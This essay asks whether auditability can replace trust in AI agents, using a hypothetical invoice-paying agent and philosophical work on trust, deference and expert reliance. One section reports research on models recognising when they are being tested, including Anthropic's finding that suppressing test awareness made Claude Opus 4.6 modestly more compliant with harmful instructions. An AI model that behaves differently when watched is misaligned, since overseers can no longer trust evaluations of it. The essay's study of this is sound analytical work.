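# Can Auditability Replace Trust in AI Systems?

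## What trust, reliance, deference and auditing mean

A system is auditable if people can reconstruct what it did, check that conduct against a standard and attribute it to someone. Auditability has become pressing with the spread of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as sending payments or changing code, with limited step-by-step direction. Some people hope that if anyone can examine an agent's logs, stated reasoning or internal workings, nobody will need to trust the agent or the company that built it. Whether that hope is sound depends partly on how people use records and partly on what trust is, and trust researchers do not agree on a definition.

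Suppose a company's AI agent pays 1,000 invoices a day. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, decides whether the money is due, sends the payment and logs the supplier's name, the amount and a one-sentence reason, such as "goods received, price matches the order". The finance manager used to approve the payments herself, but now she does other work while the agent runs. She can open the log at any time, but most days she doesn't. Is she relying on the agent, trusting it, deferring to it or auditing it?

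### Reliance and trust

Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform, whatever the grounds for that expectation. People rely in this way on a bank's payment network or an office's electricity. Trust is harder to define. The philosopher Annette Baier, in her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, distinguished the two by looking at what happens when things go wrong. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed but not let down by him, because they had counted only on his habits. For Baier, someone who trusts counts on another person's good will and is therefore open to betrayal. Reliance can also outlast trust. After somebody poisons food on the local shop's shelves, customers may stop trusting other shoppers but have no choice except to keep buying there. They may then rely on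 those shoppers' fear of the new security guards.

Baier's account has a second element, discretion, which matters more for software. When a person trusts someone with something she values, she leaves them some room to judge how to look after it. Even a child sent to post a letter has a little discretion. If the authorities have sealed the mailbox, as they did in Washington on Inauguration Day, the parent trusts the child to do something sensible, such as bring the letter home. The invoice agent constantly needs this kind of judgment, for example when a supplier writes that its bank account has changed, or when two invoices arrive for what may be a single delivery. Discretion has limits. Baier's babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has failed as a babysitter, even if he meant well, and an agent that starts renegotiating prices with suppliers has overstepped in the same way,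 even if it saves money.

Leaving discretion to others creates what Baier describes as "vulnerability to not yet noticed harm, or to disguised ill will". A surgeon or plumber who botches a job can pass the result off as an honest exercise of judgement, and the unsuspecting customer comes back. Trusting such people therefore includes trusting them not to mislead anyone about how they used their discretion. The same problem arises with the invoice log, because the agent writes the reasons itself. A manager who reads "goods received, price matches the order" has only the agent's own account of how it used its discretion, and she has to ask the warehouse to learn whether the goods really arrived.

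Here, trust means reliance on a party that has some discretion the truster does not check or control. This definition keeps discretion from Baier's account of trust but drops her requirement of good will, because philosophers dispute whether a machine could meet it. By this definition, the manager trusts her agent every day she doesn't open the log.

### What monitoring changes

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that it will do something important to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". Under this definition, a manager can trust an agent that she could check at any moment, as long as her willingness to be vulnerable does not depend on checking it. A rough test is what she would do if the agent's log broke while the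 payments continued. If she would let the agent run until someone repaired the log, she already trusts it. If she would switch it off at once, her confidence probably comes from the log.

Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish any foul play. He then runs little risk, so his cooperation doesn't show trust. Predictability is not enough for trust either. Staff can predict how a superior who always "shoots the messenger" will react to bad news, so they keep it to themselves. Mayer and colleagues argue that trust must replace direct observation where observation becomes impractical, as in self-directed work teams. It is also impractical in the finance office, where reading a single day's log at one minute per entry takes 16 hours and 40 minutes. A manager who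 wanted every entry read would need more than two full-time clerks.

When people rely on a partner because of controls, "assurance" is a better word than "trust". In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), Toshio and Midori Yamagishi use "assurance" to mean the perception that a partner's incentives will lead the partner to cooperate, and "trust" to mean a bias in how a person evaluates incomplete information about a partner. They surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents and found that the Americans were more trusting of people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. The Yamagishis had assumed that networks of committed partners, who can count on one another's cooperation, play a larger part in Japanese society, so the result fits their view that plentiful assurance can go along with less general trust.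 However, a questionnaire about attitudes in two countries cannot show that adding a control to one relationship lowers the trust within it.

Assurance can come from a mechanism as well as from an incentive. If the bank refuses every transfer above 10,000 euros and every transfer to an account outside an approved list, the manager has assurance against the largest single losses and the crudest frauds. She still trusts the agent with the transfers the bank allows. Most arrangements combine assurance and trust in this way. Baier similarly observes that customers rely on a shopkeeper's wish for profit and may also trust the shopkeeper to want no harm done.

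Enough knowledge and control would leave nothing to trust. *The Moral Weight of Trust*, an essay from the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, begins by discussing a 1992 article in which Baier reasoned that an omniscient and omnipotent God could not trust anybody, because only those with limited knowledge and control can. The log gives the manager some knowledge after the fact but no control by itself, so it brings her a little closer to having nothing to trust.

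### Deference, and trust that is well placed

Deference is accepting another's judgement in place of one's own. The bank's network makes no judgement about invoices, so the manager relies on it without deferring to it. She defers to the agent 1,000 times a day on whether the money is due. This isn't wrong in itself, and patients do the same with physicians. It becomes unexamined deference when the person deferring has never assessed whether the source deserves it. The manager has grounds for deferring if she compared the agent's decisions with her own for a month before letting it run unsupervised, but not if she installed it because a competitor had one.

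Those grounds concern the agent's trustworthiness, meaning the competence, honesty and reliability that would make trust in it well placed. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) points out that trust is an attitude of the person who trusts, while trustworthiness is a property of the other party. People can therefore trust someone who is not trustworthy, or fail to trust someone who is. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her. Prejudice about gender, race or class can cause the opposite error, leading people to withhold trust from someone who deserves it.

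The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should therefore be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. A general rise in trust would have sent Alemi more patients. Her patients' error corresponds to overreliance on AI, which means accepting a system's wrong output when the user could have rejected it. A manager who pays two clerks to recheck an agent that makes no mistakes relies on it too little. Alemi's case also shows that paperwork can mislead, since her medical degree was falsified.

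### From a record to a remedy

Someone who calls a system "auditable" or "transparent" may have any of four situations in mind, and they come apart easily.

| Step | In the finance office | Terms that belong here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A record exists | The agent writes 1,000 log entries a day | Logging |
| Someone can read it | The manager has access, and the entries hold enough detail to follow | Transparency, explanation, inspectability, auditability |
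| Someone does read it | An examiner compares a sample of payments with orders and delivery notes | Audit |
| Someone can act on what it shows | The manager can stop the agent, recover the money or make a claim against the vendor | Redress |

The four terms in the second row have different meanings. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision processes and use. Explainability means making those processes understandable to people. Opacity is the absence of explainability, when a person cannot follow a system's steps from input to output. Inspectability is the possibility of examining a system's workings, reasoning or actions, whether or not anyone does so.

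Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of a system, together with the processes around it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against predefined standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". An auditor who cannot follow the invoice agent's computations can still compare its payments with purchase orders and delivery notes. Auditing does require records, however. If nobody logged what the agent paid on Monday, an auditor would have little to check, even if the developer had published every parameter of the underlying model.

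*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing for AI agents. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility if it did not. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, and it means that the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour and reaching a verdict.

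They also show that a record can exist without being usefully readable. If a log notes each query an agent makes to a database but omits the query's arguments and the data returned, nobody can reconstruct the agent's actions, even though all of them appear in the log. Nian and colleagues therefore allow three results when an auditor tests a rule against a record: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record leaves the matter undecidable. They prove that if a rule depends on some field, and none of the relevant entries contains that field, the rule stays undecidable however many events the log holds. For example, if the company requires a human signature for payments to new suppliers but the log has no field for signatures, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether the agent obeyed.

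Under either definition, a system can be auditable even if no one ever examines it. An audit is an actual examination of conduct against a standard by an identified examiner. The manager who skims the log is inspecting it, which is less than an audit. Verma and colleagues report that the public and other outsiders do not regard a company's internal audits as credible and independent, partly because the company rarely shares the results. External auditors avoid that objection, but if they arrive after a system is already in use, harm can spread before it is remedied.

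The last row of the table is easy to forget. The European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines Verma and colleagues quote, asked separately for auditability and for "adequate and accessible redress". It was right to separate them, because finding an error doesn't correct it. If the agent pays a forged invoice on Monday and an auditor uses the log to spot it on Friday, the money may already be gone. An outside reader, such as a supplier whom the agent has wrongly refused to pay, may have the whole record but no power to change anything.

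### Whether anyone can trust a machine

So far the manager has been "trusting" software, and many philosophers would object to that verb. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) describes the dispute. On the most prominent accounts, trust is reliance plus a further attitude that makes sense only towards a being with advanced capacities for agency. Baier holds that the truster counts on the trusted party's good will, Katherine Hawley that she counts on a commitment, and others that she counts on the party's responsiveness to being trusted. On these accounts, a manager who says she trusts her payment software is either speaking metaphorically or attributing to it capacities that it lacks. Durán and Pozzi make the point with a car that will not start. Its owner can be annoyed, but demanding an apology would be out of place. Mayer and colleagues' definition also covers only parties whom the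 truster perceives as acting with volition, so it would apply to the invoice agent only if the manager sees it that way.

The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, thinks the confusion is dangerous as well as mistaken. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which people place in friends, from social trust, the reliability among strangers that laws and security technologies create. Much of what he calls social trust is assurance in the sense above. He argues that companies profit when customers mistake a service for a friend, and that conversational AI will make that mistake easier. He wants the law to place responsibility on the people and corporations who build and control AI systems.

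Other philosophers defend the ordinary practice of saying that people trust machines. In Viehoff's summary, Philip Nickel holds that a doctor trusts a diagnostic system when she gives it discretion over something of value and expects it to serve its purpose, although blame for a failure goes to the designer. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues describe a simple form of trust as planning to rely on something without gathering further information about whether it can do the job. C. Thi Nguyen's account treats trusting as relying without questioning, so people can trust even ropes. Baier says that Kant's neighbours did not trust him, but on Ferrario's or Nguyen's account they did once they stopped checking. Viehoff thinks that either concept would work for a community whose members shared it and understood how they were using it. He adds that the narrow concept also restricts people's ability to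 distrust machines, a drawback its defenders overlook.

Whether auditing can replace trust is a question even if an AI agent is not a proper object of trust. If the agent is one, the question is whether its log removes the manager's need to trust it. If it is not, she still leaves 1,000 judgements a day unchecked, and she is trusting the people behind the agent: the developers who trained the model, the vendor who sold it, and the colleague who set its payment limits. The question is then whether the log removes her need to trust those people. Which view is right does affect what a useful record contains. If only people can be objects of trust, a log entry that identifies only the software leaves the manager with no one to hold to account.

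There are three conflicting arguments about whether the log could do this. The first is that trust requires the ability to inspect, so nobody has good reason to trust an AI system whose workings or conduct they cannot examine. The second is that people reasonably rely on pilots and doctors for their safety without being able to inspect them, so they may reasonably rely on an AI system in the same way. The third is that inspectability without trust yields only unexamined deference, because being free to read a record is of little use to someone who has never judged whether its source deserves belief.

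## The argument that trust requires the ability to inspect

Many people think it reckless to trust a machine whose decisions nobody can follow. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, by the philosopher Warren von Eschenbach (2021), gives an argument for this view. He focuses mainly on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, in which a network of simple computing units adjusts a vast number of numerical parameters until its outputs fit a set of examples. A company that keeps an ordinary algorithm secret can make it transparent by disclosing it to outside experts. Disclosing a deep network's parameters achieves less, because the network may be too large and complex even for an expert to follow.

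For von Eschenbach, trusting someone means relying on a party with unchecked discretion and believing that this party would act on one's behalf, in keeping with one's interests and values. A customer can rely on a barista to get an order right without trusting the barista. An investor who hands savings to a broker needs the broker to be more than competent. If the broker earns a good return from coal power plants, knowing that the investor is committed to fighting climate change, the investor may rightly feel betrayed.

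His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have good grounds for trusting a party only if they can soundly judge that it is competent and would act on their behalf.
2. A sound judgement of this kind needs evidence.
3. If a system is opaque, the evidence has to come from seeing how and why it reaches its decisions.
4. Without transparency, therefore, nobody has good grounds for trusting an opaque system.

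One of his examples is Deep Patient, a network that researchers built to examine 12 years of medical records from 700,000 patients. He reports that it predicted illnesses such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler algorithms or people did, but that the researchers did not know how it made its predictions. By his argument, a doctor could rely on Deep Patient but would lack grounds for trusting it.

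### Competence and disposition

The first premise must be a claim about when trust is well placed, not about when people actually trust, since Zholia Alemi's patients trusted her without any sound judgement of her competence. It still has exceptions, which von Eschenbach accepts. People sometimes trust a stranger with something small to learn what the stranger is like, or to encourage the stranger to live up to that trust. The finance manager could test her agent this way by letting it pay only invoices under 100 euros for a week. Although she would have little evidence at the start, she would not be risking much.

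Von Eschenbach is right to ask about disposition as well as competence. Suppose the company has promised to pay its small suppliers within ten days, but the agent pays every invoice on the last day the contract allows, to earn interest on the cash. The manager has good reason to object, even though every payment is for the right amount and goes to the right account.

But she could learn this from the payment dates in the log, without knowing anything about the agent's internal computations. The broker's client could find the coal plants in a list of holdings. In both cases the evidence about disposition comes from conduct, which casts doubt on the premise that it must come from seeing how the system works.

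### Whether the evidence must concern inner workings

Von Eschenbach thinks people want the reason for a particular decision, rather than a view of the system's internal workings. He points out that complete knowledge of a person's brain functions would not by itself give anyone grounds for trusting that person, and he thinks the same holds for a network. A patient doesn't need to learn the biology behind a treatment, but does need to see that the doctor is competent and chose the treatment in the patient's interests.

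If the argument required a complete view, it would rule out trust in any deep network, even by its builders. Durán and Pozzi explain why with a thought experiment in which a deep network is stopped partway through a computation. No person or group could fully describe its state at that moment, work out the previous state or predict the next one.

Developers have built tools that give reasons for individual decisions, but it is doubtful whether those reasons describe how the network reached them. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe one such tool, called LIME. When a network refuses someone a loan, LIME constructs a much simpler formula that would also have refused that applicant. The bank can then tell the applicant that, say, a higher income would have changed the decision. Another applicant would get a different formula, because each formula approximates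 the network only for similar cases. Babic and colleagues regard explanations produced this way as rationalisations. Von Eschenbach similarly worries that such tools may give people reason to trust the simplified model but not the system it is supposed to explain. Durán and Pozzi add that the explaining tool could itself be biased or incomplete, so a sceptic would want a second tool to check the first, and a third to check the second.

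Babic and colleagues argue that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and its decisions are justifiable. Their argument depends on a distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. They imagine a man who suspects he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood to have it tested, because that is less trouble than going to his doctor. His wish to know explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because the doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

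Courts already work with this distinction. An American appeals judge who reviews a trial decision usually accepts the facts as the trial court found them and asks whether the stated legal reasons are sound. The appeals judge doesn't try to find out what motivated the trial judge, even when there is reason to suspect a bias towards the police. Babic and colleagues want people to review algorithmic decisions in the same way. A patient near the bottom of a queue for kidneys learns little from a list of variables that put him there. He needs to know whether his place is fair, given how badly each patient needs a kidney, how likely each transplant is to succeed and whether race played any part. Babic and colleagues think people have to do this moral reasoning themselves, and doubt that anyone could or should automate it.

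In the finance office, suppose the agent refuses an invoice because the price is 12% higher on the invoice than on the purchase order. The computation behind the refusal may have had more to do with the layout of the page, which resembled some earlier forgeries. The supplier and the manager can still settle whether the refusal was correct by comparing two documents. (Whether the sentence in the log accurately reports the agent's reasoning is a separate matter.)

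A justification for each decision is not always enough. The agent might refuse small suppliers' invoices when the price is 1% too high, but let large suppliers exceed the agreed price by 5%. Each refusal would have a valid reason, so someone would have to compare many decisions to see the unfairness. But that comparison also requires only records of the payments and refusals.

Babic and colleagues go further and deny that understanding is either necessary or sufficient for trust. To show that it isn't necessary, they point to paracetamol. Scientists still do not fully know how it relieves pain, but people have trusted it for decades because of clinical trials and the institutions that approve medicines. Babic and colleagues also imagine a simple, fully transparent algorithm that allocates organs fairly, except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Anyone who understood this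 algorithm would trust it less, so understanding isn't sufficient either.

The sports car example also shows why inspection is useful. Someone who could read the algorithm would find the absurd rule at once, while someone who had only its results would find it much later, and only after thinking to record what cars the patients drove. Inspection may therefore reveal reasons for distrust better than it supplies reasons for trust, and a buyer of an AI agent has a strong interest in both.

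### Good behaviour for the wrong reasons

In a footnote, Babic and colleagues mention one exception to their courtroom comparison. If an appeals judge saw evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe, the motive would be relevant. They treat this as an extreme case, but it points to the best reason for wanting to look inside a system. Even if the bribed judge reached the right verdict for sound stated reasons, that verdict is no evidence of how the judge will rule when the other side pays. Trust always concerns future decisions, and motives matter more for predicting those than for assessing past ones.

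The same difficulty can arise in the finance office without any dishonesty. Suppose the manager tries out two agents for a month, and every forged invoice that month happens to come from a new supplier. One agent compares each invoice with the delivery notes. The other has learned only to reject unusual-looking invoices from new suppliers. Both catch every forgery, so their records are identical. In the fourth month, a criminal takes over the email account of a supplier the company has used for ten years and sends a forged invoice. The first agent rejects it, but the second pays it. Inspecting how each agent made its decisions could have revealed the difference before the company lost any money. A better trial could have done so too, but only if someone had thought to include a forgery from an old supplier.

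Better tests help less if a system can detect that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked them which came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

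Recognising a test is harmless unless it changes behaviour, and there is some evidence that it does. For its safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) suppressed the internal activity by which the model represents that it is being tested. According to a passage from the report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while other results changed little. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more innocent explanation, that wondering about tests is part of how the model spots attempts at misuse and would protect users in real conditions too. Mowshowitz remarks that it should not be hard to test which explanation is right.

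Other results suggest that the effect is small so far. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, appears largely able to tell tests from real use internally, but that this awareness has had only modest effects on its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. A small effect can still matter. If an agent makes one wrong payment per 1,000 in tests and two per 1,000 in use, a company that makes 1,000 payments a day will average one more wrong payment a day than the tests predicted.

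The manager could also check the agent without looking inside it, by comparing a random sample of last week's payments with the delivery notes. Since nobody had chosen the sample when the agent made the payments, the agent could not have behaved better for the ones she would check. This works well against small, frequent errors but badly against a rare and very large one, because the money may be gone before anyone notices a problem. The premise about inner workings is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is plausible where a single failure would be severe and the system might recognise any test for it.

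### Who has to look

Even when someone should inspect a system, it need not be the person who trusts it. Von Eschenbach accepts that most users could not follow the explanations that experts can get from a network. These users have to take the word of an expert, or of a group of experts who have tried the system out. Strictly speaking, he says, they trust the experts, and they could do so while remaining sceptical of the technology.

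This leads him to a milder conclusion than his argument suggests. He thinks people should place their trust in what he calls the socio-technical system, meaning an AI tool and the people and institutions around it. For a network that diagnoses cancer, these include doctors, technicians, hospital administrators, insurers, designers and auditors. The patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts the technician, and the technician "presumably" understands the explanations of what the network does. If people have good grounds for trusting the whole system, they may use an opaque network even for serious decisions, because the network doesn't decide alone.

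Much depends on that "presumably", because von Eschenbach himself says that a deep network may never be transparent to anyone. If the technician cannot understand the explanations either, the doctor and the patient are relying on an insight that nobody has. Their trust might still be well placed, but it would need other grounds, such as clinical trials of the kind that support paracetamol.

So the claim that trust requires inspection could mean any of four things:

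- I must inspect the system myself.
- I must be able to inspect it.
- Someone competent must be able to inspect it.
- Inspection must be possible in principle.

If the manager had to inspect every payment herself, she could not keep up with the log, and she would have nothing left to trust the agent with. Trust can't require that much checking, because she could then trust the agent only once she no longer needed to. If she inspected only a sample, she would still be trusting the agent with the other payments.

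Von Eschenbach's argument is about evidence, so it does not support the more reasonable-sounding requirement that she only be able to inspect. She could not make sense of the network's parameters. She can open the log, but it gives nobody any evidence until someone does. The vendor might be more careful because she could look, which would give her some assurance but would not tell her whether the agent checks delivery notes.

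Requiring that a system be inspectable in principle excludes nothing if it ignores human limits, because someone with unlimited time and intelligence could trace every step of any computer program. The requirement is more useful if it means that the materials for an investigation must be kept. A vendor that replaced the model every week and kept neither the old version nor its logs would fail, because nobody could find out what caused a bad payment. Keeping those materials is a sensible minimum for any agent that handles money, but it gives the manager no reason to expect that the next payment will be correct.

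The most plausible requirement is that someone competent must have inspected the system and the manager must have reason to believe that person's report. This fits von Eschenbach's chain from patient to technician, and it is how people come to trust medicines. The inspector needs to examine the system's inner workings only where evidence from its conduct is too weak.

However, competence is not enough without access. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment (whether its behaviour fits what its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Suppressing that recognition, as Anthropic did, requires access to the model's internals, which the developer controls for a commercial model. If the manager's agent could lose the company a lot of money in one payment, she should ask the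 vendor whether any outsider has had such access and what they found.

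## The argument that people rely on what they cannot inspect

A manager who takes an outside evaluator's word about her payment agent is relying on someone else's word, as everyone does for most of their beliefs. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he holds without evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because its carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these, but not for all of them, because there is too much for one lifetime and some of it would make sense to him only after long training.

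### Experts and the ideal of thinking for oneself

Hardwig argues that a belief can be rational even if the person who holds it cannot inspect the evidence for it. Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient what is causing his irregular heartbeat. The patient has not done the research behind the diagnosis, could not do it, and might not follow it if she explained. But if he has good reason to think she has done the work needed to have evidence, Hardwig considers his belief rational. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what others had found out.

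The patient's reasons for accepting the diagnosis are unusual because they concern the cardiologist rather than his own heart. Learning that she has evidence does not strengthen the case for her diagnosis. Hardwig says that a chain of people who rely on one another must therefore end with someone who has the evidence.

This conflicts with the old ideal of thinking for oneself, which Kant gave as a rule for avoiding error and Hardwig calls romantic and unrealistic. A person who followed it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. The patient may raise a good objection, but only the cardiologist and her colleagues can tell whether it is good. If he asks a second doctor about the first, he still depends on an expert. Hardwig thinks the patient shouldn't diagnose himself even after reading up on his condition.

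Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists had spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the article. Either a person can know something without personally having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

Klemens Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, quotes a second paper by Hardwig, from 1991, which concludes that scientists have to trust one another, including one another's character. Self-interest often won't keep researchers honest, because their colleagues catch cheats too rarely. Kappel also notices a gap in the argument, because if the patient has good reason to believe that his doctor has good reasons, he is relying on a justified belief and doesn't need trust. Trust matters where people lack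 enough evidence that others have done their part. Kappel thinks it can still give them knowledge, as long as they discriminate between sources and would stop believing one that showed signs of trouble. After a month of comparing her agent's decisions with her own, the finance manager has a justified belief about ordinary invoices, but she is trusting the agent with any kind of invoice that didn't come up that month.

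Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can have good reason to rely on experts whose reasoning they cannot assess.
2. What makes this reasonable is evidence that the expert is reliable.
3. People can have evidence of the same kind about an opaque AI system.
4. They can therefore have good reason to rely on an AI system that they cannot inspect.

Hardwig makes a good case for the first premise. The second leaves out something important about experts, and the third depends on how much evidence a record of good performance provides.

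### Medicines and reliable processes

The favourite comparison is with medicine, where paracetamol is one of several examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials refuted the theory. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because these people were getting cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

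Defenders of opaque medical AI argue that careful testing should count for more than an explanation of why something ought to work. They add that doctors' judgements often rest on associations the doctors could not spell out. Critics reply that a diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor interprets it properly, so a slightly less accurate system that doctors understand may do more good. Trials could settle these claims about patients' health case by case.

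Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, supply a theory for the defenders' view. They discuss computer simulations, which scientists use to study subjects such as the climate. A person may be unable to follow a simulation because the computer generates and discards the steps too quickly for her to access them, or because she has access but not enough time to check each one. If scientists had to check every step before believing a result, they could believe hardly any of their simulations.

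Durán and Formanek therefore drop that requirement. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if nobody can follow the process. Evidence of reliability has to come from outside the computation, and they name four sources for it:

- verification and validation, which test whether the program computes correctly and whether its results match the world
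- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the assumptions
- the history of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the knowledge of experts

In a later version, Durán and Pozzi give more weight to scientific debate. An AI system from the company BenevolentAI identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned, without needing to inspect the system's inner workings, that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the company's team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them.

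Durán and Pozzi also point out weaknesses in the theory. Users may have only a few indicators of reliability and give them too much weight. A system can also be reliable overall and still tell one cancer patient that he is healthy. Their definition also sets a low standard, since a reliable algorithm only has to consistently produce outputs of scientific value "more often than not". An agent that paid 600 of its 1,000 daily invoices correctly would meet this standard, but the finance manager would be right to switch it off, so she needs to know how often it fails.

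### Running the black box

*Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) defines trust as a judgement of how likely a system is to fulfil a stated contract, such as a given level of accuracy or fairness. This is narrower than trust in a party with discretion, and it leaves out good will. Shen claims that the way to find out whether a system will fulfil its contract is to run it, and distinguishes four levels of access. At the lowest level, people don't know that a system is making decisions about them. At the second, they know but can run the system only to a limited extent. At the third, they can run it as often as they like on any input. At the highest, they can also understand its internal workings.

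Shen argues that being able to run a system at will is enough to evaluate trust in it, so interpretability (the ability to understand its inner workings) isn't necessary. This follows almost directly from the definitions. If trust concerns only how a system behaves, someone who can observe its behaviour on every relevant task needs nothing else to evaluate it. Shen concedes that doing so can take enormous effort.

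Shen qualifies the claim that interpretability is not sufficient, accepting that internal knowledge may be enough for simple systems and simple contracts, as when a programmer reads a short program and sees that it works. Longer programs need to be tested. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned users about bugs in some code because "I have only proved it correct, not tried it".

Shen also admits that looking inside can save a lot of testing, especially when nobody has stated exactly what the system should do. In one example, researchers found that an image classifier was using spoons to recognise chocolate sauce. Anyone who learns this can predict that the classifier will make mistakes when a picture contains only one of the two. A tester might have run thousands of pictures before noticing the pattern. The finance manager is in a similar position, because she can run as many trial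 invoices as she likes but cannot list every situation in which she wants the agent to behave sensibly.

### What 1,000 clean runs are worth

Suppose the manager's agent has made 1,000 payments without an error. If each payment fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)^1000. This is about 5% when *p* is 0.3%, and lower when *p* is higher. The manager can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

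The clean record does not rule out an error rate of 0.3%, which would mean 30 wrong payments a day if the vendor's customers together make 10,000. An agent that gets one payment in 1,000 wrong has a 37% chance of making 1,000 payments without an error. The true rate may be much lower than 0.3%, or even zero.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that limit, with 10,000 runs a day |
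| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 3% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 30 |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | about 3 |
| 100,000 | about 0.003% | about one every three days |

Showing that the manager's agent fails no more than once in a million payments would take about 3 million payments without a failure, which is more than eight years of work for the agent.

Even these figures hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose the 1,000 invoices came from only 20 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's layout either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The manager then has 20 trials, not 1,000, and the agent might misread the layouts of up to 14% of suppliers. Failures can also affect many customers at about the same time, because if all their agents run on the same model, a forgery that fools one will probably fool the rest.

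A second assumption is that the system stays the same. One aspirin tablet works much like another, but a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Shen's analysis treats an AI system as a fixed function without memory, which always gives the same output for the same input. To the manager, an agent that keeps notes on suppliers doesn't behave like that, because yesterday's invoices can affect how it handles today's. Strictly, she should check another 1,000 payments after every update.

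The record must also come from conditions like those in which the system will be used. Shen mentions early medical systems that developers trained at one hospital and wrongly expected to work at another. Sometimes using a system changes the conditions. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. The asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network to decide who needed intensive care, it might have sent those patients home. Unlike drugs, payment agents also face criminals who watch what gets through and change their forgeries accordingly.

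Someone also has to notice the failures. If the agent pays for goods that never arrived and nobody checks with the warehouse, the payment counts as a success.

A failure rate also doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. The misdiagnosed cancer patient gains nothing from the system's good average. When the harm is financial, the manager can limit it separately. If her bank refuses every transfer above 10,000 euros, and three of her 1,000 daily payments go wrong, she loses at most 30,000 euros that day. That is still a lot, but she can compare it with the cost of employing clerks. She can make that comparison because the bank caps each transfer, and the agent's record alone could not limit her losses in this way.

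### What stands behind experts, drugs and bridges

The main reply to the argument is that the analogy leaves out most of what makes it reasonable to rely on experts. A cardiologist's colleagues can follow her reasoning, and a medical authority can stop her practising. Drug companies must satisfy regulators before they sell a drug. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is hallucination really why AI cannot be trusted?*, hypothesises that people can trust each other without seeing into each other's minds because groups detect and punish betrayal.

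Hardwig's paper offers some support for the same reply. He allows laypeople to refuse to defer to an expert they suspect of having a stake in the answer, lying, or covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less between experts, he says, because experts can test one another's arguments on the merits. So when laypeople defer to an expert they can't check, they rely partly on other people who can.

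Inkeri Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, develops the reply furthest. Many philosophers of science hold that scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another, in a sense that involves honesty and responsibility. Peer review, training and careful documentation set limits on this trust. Using an instrument also involves trusting the people who make it. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers and builders, and a scientist who doesn't understand her microscope trusts the people who do.

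With many AI systems, even the developers cannot follow the computation, so the chain of reliance that Hardwig describes doesn't end with anyone who has the reasons for a particular result. Koskinen calls this reliance blind. She is especially concerned about choices that involve values, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer real cases. In an ordinary instrument, somebody made those choices and can answer for them, but training a network may settle some of them without anyone deciding.

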